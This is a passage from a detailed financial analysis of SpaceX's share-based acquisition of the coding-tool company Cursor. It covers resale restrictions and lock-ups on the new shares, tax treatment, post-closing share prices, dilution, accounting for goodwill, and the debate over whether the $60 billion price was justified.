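Cursor's owners got their shares on August 14, so the six-month period ends in mid-February 2027 and the one-year period in August 2027. SpaceX also had to lift the transfer restriction recorded against each holder's shares. Under the merger agreement, a holder who wants to sell needs a letter to SpaceX and, during the first year, a lawyer's opinion as well.

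SpaceX could shorten the wait by registering the shares for resale. The merger agreement mentions a "Resale Registration Statement" in a clause about tax opinions, but doesn't define it there or set a date for it. By early December, there was no sign that SpaceX had filed one.

#### The lock-up

Cursor's owners also had to accept a lock-up in the letter of transmittal. SpaceX doesn't have to lift the transfer restriction until the lock-up ends, even if Rule 144 would allow a sale. SpaceX left the text of the letter (Exhibit C to the merger agreement) out of the filing too, so the length of the lock-up isn't public.

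Exhibit D of the merger agreement, titled "Form of IPO Lock-Up Agreement", is a form that Cursor itself would have had to sign if the deal had collapsed and SpaceX had paid the fee in shares. It does not set when Cursor's owners and staff could sell the shares they received in the deal.

The main lock-up on SpaceX's earlier shareholders was due to end on December 8, according to Autobound's *SpaceX* (2026), an automated summary of a news report. If Cursor's owners had the same end date, Rule 144 would still keep most of them from selling on Nasdaq for another two months. The lock-up itself would delay those sales only if it lasted beyond mid-February or if SpaceX registered the shares earlier.

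Lock-ups are meant to prevent a rush of sales. One person told Fortune (2026) that the effect on the price "could be catastrophic" if all of SpaceX's locked-up shareholders were free to sell at once. The 389 million shares for Cursor's existing stock would have increased SpaceX's float at the time by about a quarter. A sharp fall in the price would also have hurt Cursor's owners, who were now SpaceX shareholders.

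#### Staff awards had an easier route

SpaceX agreed to register the shares issued under the converted staff awards "as soon as practicable" after the closing. Companies usually do this on Form S-8, a short registration form for shares issued to employees. Once the form is in effect, employees can normally sell their shares soon after their units vest or they exercise their options.

The letter of transmittal went to holders of Cursor shares, so its lock-up probably didn't cover units and options. Employees may still have faced other limits, such as the bans on trading that listed companies often impose on staff in the weeks before quarterly results.

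### Postponing the tax

SpaceX and Cursor designed the merger as a "reorganization" under Section 368(a) of the US tax code. In a reorganization, shareholders generally don't pay tax on their gain when they swap their old shares for new ones. They pay when they sell the new shares, on a gain calculated from the original cost of the old ones.

The fund that paid $10 million and received SpaceX shares worth $20.5 million owes no tax at closing on its $10.5 million gain. Its taxable gain will be $15 million if it later sells the shares for $25 million, or zero if it sells them for $10 million.

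This mattered more than usual because the owners couldn't sell their new shares. A founder who had paid almost nothing for a stake worth $2.5 billion would otherwise have owed about $500 million in tax, at an assumed rate of 20%, with no easy way to raise the money. The tax bill would have stayed the same even if the share price had fallen before the founder could sell.

To get this treatment, the deal had to meet several tests. SpaceX merged a temporary subsidiary, X67 Inc., into Cursor, which survived as a company. In this kind of merger, the buyer generally has to acquire at least 80% of the other company with its own voting shares. SpaceX should have passed that test easily, because it paid in voting Class A shares and used cash only for fractions of shares and possibly for shareholders who demanded a court valuation.

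The agreement also required SpaceX to merge Cursor a second time, into a limited liability company, if either company's lawyers couldn't confirm that the first merger qualified. SpaceX had to do this only if it would solve the problem without seriously harming either company. The tax rules for such a two-step deal allow the buyer to pay a larger part of the price in cash.

The two companies had to report the merger as a reorganization and avoid doing anything that would disqualify it. But the merger could close without a favourable tax opinion, and the companies' agreement doesn't bind the tax authorities. Cursor's owners therefore faced a risk, probably small, that the authorities would reject that treatment.

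Postponing tax helped people who held shares more than people who held awards. Employees generally owe income tax on the full value of a stock unit when they receive the share. The tax on options depends on their type and is often due when the employee exercises them.

### SpaceX's share price after the closing

Once the deal closed, Cursor's owners bore the risk that SpaceX's share price would fall. Someone whose Cursor shares were worth $1 million under the formula received about 7,742 SpaceX shares, valued at $129.16 each. The table shows what those shares were worth later.

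| Date | SpaceX share price | Value of the 7,742 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging window | $129.16 | $1,000,000 |
| August 13 (day before closing) | $141.29 | $1,094,000 |
| End of August | $143.69 | $1,112,000 |
| September 23 | $148.36 | $1,149,000 |
| End of September | $150.86 | $1,168,000 |
| October 6 (highest in this table) | $171.92 | $1,331,000 |
| October 23 | $147.49 | $1,142,000 |
| End of October | $134.70 | $1,043,000 |
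| November 27, before trading opened (lowest after closing) | $127.44 | $987,000 |
| End of November | $139.77 | $1,082,000 |
| December 4 (latest) | $132.01 | $1,022,000 |

The month-end prices come from Digrin's page on *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)*, and the other September and October prices come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Shares Fall 0.59% Over Monthlong Period Through Oct. 23* (2026). Investing.com's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)* showed the latest price, $132.01, on Saturday, December 5. The market was closed that day, so this should be Friday's close. It was almost 5% below the previous close.

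These are prices on selected dates, and the shares may have gone higher or lower in between. The November low is the least certain. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026) gave a price of $127.44 about three hours before Nasdaq opened, which could be the last close before Thanksgiving or an early price from that morning. The shares were already up 6% that day, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Shares Rise 6% as U.S. Trading Resumes After Thanksgiving* (2026). If the $127.44 includes that rise, the previous close was about $120, and the $1 million had fallen to about $931,000.

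On October 20 SpaceX reported third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion, up 161% from a year earlier, and net income of $4.4 billion. The shares rose 7.8% the next day but fell 9.1% the day after that, erasing the gain.

The 389 million SpaceX shares that Cursor's former shareholders received were worth $50.3 billion at the average price used in the formula, $66.9 billion on October 6 and $49.6 billion at $127.44 a share. On December 4 they were worth $51.4 billion, about 2% more than under the formula.

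Most of these shareholders couldn't have taken their profit on October 6 because their shares were still restricted. Unless SpaceX registers the shares sooner, holders who want to sell on Nasdaq will have to wait until at least mid-February and accept the price at that time. By then they will have been exposed to changes in the share price for six months, about three times the 59 days between signing and closing, when the formula protected them.

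## What the deal cost SpaceX's shareholders

The merger reduced existing shareholders' stake in SpaceX from 100% to about 97.1%. If every award held by Cursor's staff becomes a share, their stake falls to about 96.6%. Whether this was a good trade depends on what Cursor is worth and what SpaceX's shares were really worth in August.

### Dilution

Nordqvist put the dilution at about 3% by dividing the 391 million shares allocated at closing by the 13.18 billion that existed in late July. The existing shareholders gave up a slightly smaller percentage of the company, because the new shares also count toward the total. The table shows both percentages.

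| | New shares and awards | Compared with 13.18 billion | Part of the enlarged company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocated at closing | 391 million | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| With unvested units and options | 465 million | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| The same total at the offer price of $135 | 444 million | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| The same total at $192.50, the last close before signing | 312 million | 2.4% | 2.3% |

On June 4, before SpaceX's shares had a market price, Tully forecast dilution of around 3.5%. Total dilution, including awards, was almost exactly that, because the average price in August was close to the offer price. The fall in the share price between signing and closing reduced existing shareholders' stake by a further 1.1% of the company.

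The 3.4% figure is a little too high because it includes the awards held by Cursor's staff but not those already held by SpaceX's own staff.

The loss of voting power was much smaller. In mid-October, SpaceX had 8.25 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 5.33 billion Class B shares with ten, according to its quarterly report. The 391 million shares carry only about 0.6% of those votes. SpaceX's prospectus had put Musk's voting power after the IPO at 82.3%, assuming the underwriters sold the extra shares, so the Cursor deal reduced it by about half a percentage point. His economic stake shrank by the same proportion as everyone else's.

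### The price compared with Cursor's revenue

Cursor's annualized revenue was $2 billion when SpaceX announced the option in April, so the price was 30 times revenue, according to PitchBook. By June, annualized revenue had risen to about $2.6 billion, which lowered the multiple to 23. SpaceX gave no newer revenue figure when the merger closed.

The two revenue figures may not be comparable. Nordqvist describes the $2.6 billion as revenue from business customers only, while Barchart presents it as Cursor's total annualized revenue. If the $2.6 billion excludes revenue from individual subscribers, the true multiple in June was below 23.

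Annualized revenue, or run rate, is usually one recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so Cursor's $2.6 billion run rate meant it was taking in about $217 million a month. For a company growing this fast, the run rate is far above the past year's sales. Sacra put Cursor's run rate at $200 million in April 2025, a tenth of what it was a year later. If revenue grew at a steady percentage rate over those 12 months, Cursor's sales for the period came to about $780 million, and the $60 billion price was 77 times that.

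The run rate is still more useful to a buyer, who gets the future sales and not the past ones. But it assumes that customers will keep spending at the latest month's rate, and developers can easily switch tools. On SpaceX's August results call, Musk specified that a forecast of $1 trillion for 2030 meant revenue, not a run rate, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### Why SpaceX's accounts may not show $60 billion

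Under US accounting rules, a company that pays in shares records the purchase using the share price on the day the merger takes effect, not the seven-day average that set the number of shares. At $141.29, the last price before the merger, the 391 million shares were worth $55.3 billion. Each $1 change in the share price changes that value by about $0.4 billion.

The portion of the staff awards earned by working for Cursor before the closing adds to the purchase price. The rest counts as pay for future work, which SpaceX records as an expense over the years in which staff earn it. At the August 13 price, the unvested units alone were worth $4.1 billion.

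The Revest Agreements could make more of the $60 billion count as pay rather than purchase price. Accounting rules generally treat shares as pay if a founder has to keep working to keep them. As a hypothetical example, if three founders agreed to earn half of their shares again, the recorded price would fall by about $4 billion. The recorded price could therefore be above or below $60 billion without any change in what SpaceX handed over.

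SpaceX then has to divide the price among the things it bought. It puts a value on Cursor's cash, software, brand and customer relationships, subtracts the debts, and calls the remainder goodwill. Suppose the recorded price is $57 billion and SpaceX values the software, brand and customer relationships at $12 billion (both invented). Cursor's other assets, less its liabilities, came to about $2.55 billion at the end of January. Ignoring tax, the goodwill is

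57 − 12 − 2.55 = $42.45 billion.

SpaceX expected most of the price to become goodwill, according to its prospectus. This makes its future profits look better, because goodwill stays in the accounts at its full value unless a test, which companies carry out at least once a year, shows that it has lost value. SpaceX has to write off software and customer relationships over their useful lives, so $12 billion spread over six years would reduce profit by $2 billion a year.

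That test applies to the whole business unit that the goodwill belongs to. If SpaceX runs Cursor as part of a larger AI unit, income from renting out data centres could prevent a write-down even if Cursor does badly. A write-down would be strong evidence that SpaceX had overpaid, but the absence of one would be little evidence that it had not.

Readers can check these estimates against the note on acquisitions in SpaceX's quarterly accounts. SpaceX can revise its first figures for up to a year after the closing.

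### What paying in shares saved

SpaceX had $24.7 billion in cash at the end of 2025 and $51.3 billion at the end of September 2026, after an IPO that raised $86.2 billion. Paying $60 billion in cash in August would have left it almost $9 billion short by the end of September, unless it had borrowed, sold investments or spent less.

SpaceX had other uses for the money. Its capital spending was $19.6 billion in the third quarter alone (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Analysts expected it to spend about $70 billion for the whole year and $197 billion in the 2028 financial year.

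Borrowing the $60 billion would also have been expensive. At an assumed rate of 6%, SpaceX would have paid $3.6 billion a year in interest, more than Cursor's annualized revenue in June.

But the shares had a cost, because SpaceX could have sold them for cash. In the IPO it received $86.2 billion for about 639 million shares. For Cursor it gave 465 million shares and awards, nearly three-quarters as many, and the only cash it received was whatever Cursor had in the bank. Existing shareholders would have ended up with the same percentage of the company if SpaceX had sold 465 million shares at $129.16 and paid Cursor's owners the $60 billion in cash.

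Selling that many shares in August would have cost SpaceX more than giving them to Cursor's owners. SpaceX would have had to pay underwriters and probably accept a lower price, since investors were already absorbing the shares released from the first lock-up. Cursor's owners took the shares at the average market price, even though most of them couldn't sell until February.

### If SpaceX's shares were overvalued or undervalued

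To see who gains if the market price was wrong, let v be the true value of a SpaceX share before the deal and C the true value of Cursor to SpaceX, in billions of dollars. Treat all 465 million shares and awards as ordinary shares. After the deal, each share is worth

(13.18v + C) ÷ (13.18 + 0.465).

This is higher than v whenever C is greater than 0.465v, so existing shareholders gain if Cursor is worth more than the true value of the shares SpaceX gave for it.

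Suppose Cursor is worth $60 billion, but a SpaceX share is worth $80, below the $129.16 used in the deal. SpaceX is then worth $1,054 billion without Cursor and $1,114 billion, or $81.67 a share, with it. Existing shareholders gain $1.67 a share, about $22 billion in total. Cursor's owners and staff give up a company worth $60 billion and get shares worth $38 billion.

Now suppose a SpaceX share is really worth $200. The combined company is then worth $2,696 billion, or $197.59 a share. Existing shareholders lose $2.41 a share, or about $32 billion in total, and Cursor's side gets shares worth $92 billion.

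| True value of a SpaceX share | Gain or loss for existing shareholders | True value of what Cursor's side received |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | +$22 billion | $38 billion |
| $129.16 | none | $60 billion |
| $200 | −$32 billion | $92 billion |

The top row shows a gain only in comparison with not doing the deal. Anyone who paid $135 for a share worth $80 has still made a bad investment, and the Cursor purchase offsets less than $2 of the loss.

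### The dispute over the price

PitchBook's analysts called 30 times revenue "rich but not irrational" for a coding tool that was selling well to businesses. They treated the $60 billion as the $50 billion valuation from Cursor's funding talks plus $10 billion for the risk in the joint model training. They objected mainly to the AI business that Cursor was joining. By their account, SpaceX had used $17.5 billion to pay down xAI's debt and had also spent heavily on data centres, with no clear path to catching up with the leading AI companies. They asked whether Starship and Starlink would be better uses of the capital.

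The deal used none of the cash SpaceX raised in its IPO, so it took no cash from rockets or satellites. But SpaceX issued new shares equal to 3.4% of the company to buy Cursor, and it could have sold those shares to pay for rockets instead.

PitchBook also expected SpaceX to buy Cursor only if the joint training produced a good model, and otherwise to pay the $10 billion. SpaceX committed to the deal in June, two months before Grok 4.6 came out. Its leaders may have seen encouraging results by then, but outside shareholders had no way to check.

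Tully criticized SpaceX for using "vastly overvalued shares as currency" to pay 20 to 30 times revenue for a company whose profits weren't public. But if the shares were vastly overvalued, the real price to SpaceX's existing shareholders was well below $60 billion, and the multiple of revenue was lower too. Morningstar's *SpaceX: $60 Billion Equity Issue to Acquire Cursor*, a research note on the June announcement, estimated that a SpaceX share was worth $62. At that value, SpaceX gave up about $29 billion for Cursor, or 11 times Cursor's annualized revenue. Cursor's owners had the most reason to worry about overvaluation, because they were being paid in the shares.

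Tully's argument is stronger as a warning that a company able to pay with expensive shares may become less careful about what it buys. Shareholders who stay are left with those acquisitions after the share price has come down.

#### The case for the deal

In its prospectus, SpaceX justified the deal by saying that Cursor would give it training data and a new outlet for its models. Sacra similarly argues that SpaceX was repeating a strategy that had worked in rockets, where it made most of the parts itself and cut launch costs from $10,000 per kilogram to about $100. In AI, it would own everything from the chips to the coding tool.

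The comparison is weaker than it looks because $100 per kilogram is closer to a goal for Starship than to a price customers pay today, and Starship had not yet entered commercial service in October. Owning the supply chain also helps only if the parts are good. Developers who can choose among several models have no reason to use Grok just because the same company owns the editor.

The deal also compares well on revenue multiples. At $129.16 a share, SpaceX's market value was about $1.7 trillion, or 54 times its annualized second-quarter revenue. It used those shares to buy Cursor at 23 times revenue. Cursor added about 8% to SpaceX's annualized revenue, while the number of shares and awards grew by only 3.5%.

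Critics can reply that a dollar of revenue isn't worth the same in every business. Starlink owns its satellites, while Cursor has relied heavily on models it has to pay other companies for. If those payments use up most of Cursor's revenue, that revenue is worth much less to shareholders than Starlink's.

Morningstar, which valued SpaceX at $62 a share, called the deal "more or less value-neutral". At that value, the 312 million shares and awards needed at the last closing price before signing were worth about $19 billion, so a neutral deal implies that Cursor was worth about $19 billion too, far less than the $60 billion price. Morningstar had also lowered its estimate for SpaceX from $63 a share, which suggests an even lower value for Cursor. This is only a rough inference, because one dollar a share is $13 billion across the whole company and the estimates are rounded. By August, SpaceX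 had to hand over another 153 million shares and awards, worth $9.5 billion at $62 each, which turned a neutral deal into a poor one on the same assumptions.

Morningstar saw most of the possible gain from Cursor in an unlikely best case, where stronger AI revenue raised the value of a SpaceX share from $154 to $169. Across 13.18 billion shares, the extra $15 per share comes to almost $200 billion.

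The more an investor thinks SpaceX's shares are worth, the more Cursor has to be worth to justify the deal. Morgan Stanley's target price is $300. If the shares were already worth that much, SpaceX gave up $139 billion for Cursor, or 54 times Cursor's annualized revenue. A target price is a forecast of the future price, so an investor who agrees with Morgan Stanley would put the cost somewhat lower. Still, anyone who thinks the shares were undervalued in August should have wanted SpaceX to pay in cash, borrow or wait.

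### Cursor's business since August

On the day of the closing, Musk told Cursor's staff in a video meeting that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. In April, PitchBook had called the option a clear admission that xAI was behind. For SpaceX's defenders, this gap is why the purchase made sense, but they have yet to show that Cursor is closing it. Two months after the closing, SpaceX's own AI software was still overshadowed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*.

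Cursor can explain only a small part of the third-quarter increase in SpaceX's AI revenue, although the summary above Gerut's article lists the acquisition among the causes. AI revenue rose from $2.56 billion to $7.56 billion in one quarter, and SpaceX owned Cursor for 48 days of that quarter. At an annualized $2.6 billion, Cursor would have brought in about $340 million in that time, or 7% of the $5 billion increase. Even if its revenue had doubled since June, it would account for only 14%.

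Most of the rest came from renting out data centres. KSL's report names Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI as customers and compares the business to a cloud provider's. Anthropic's rent alone comes to $3.75 billion a quarter at the full rate. SpaceX would have had this income without buying Cursor, so the strong quarter is not evidence for or against the price it paid.

In August, SpaceX's finance chief said the company's target of $100 billion in annualized revenue by December was within reach because of cloud contracts and the Cursor deal, Fortune reported. At its June level, Cursor's revenue would make up less than 3% of that target.

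Cursor's profit would be a better test. SpaceX earned $4.4 billion in the third quarter, or $17.6 billion at an annual rate. Cursor's former shareholders received 2.9% of the company, so Cursor has to add about $500 million a year in profit to keep the other shareholders' profit per share the same. That is about 20% of its annualized revenue in June. The required profit rises if SpaceX's other profits grow.

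It is also still unclear whether SpaceX will push developers towards Grok and lose some of them as a result, as PitchBook warned it might. When the merger closed, the companies hadn't said whether Cursor would keep offering rivals' models on the same terms. Cursor's website promotes Grok and Composer in its "Models" menu, but customers may still have access to other models. In its closing announcement, Cursor promised customers more capable models at lower cost. If Grok becomes good and cheap enough, developers may choose it without being pushed, and SpaceX would keep money that Cursor now pays to rival model makers.
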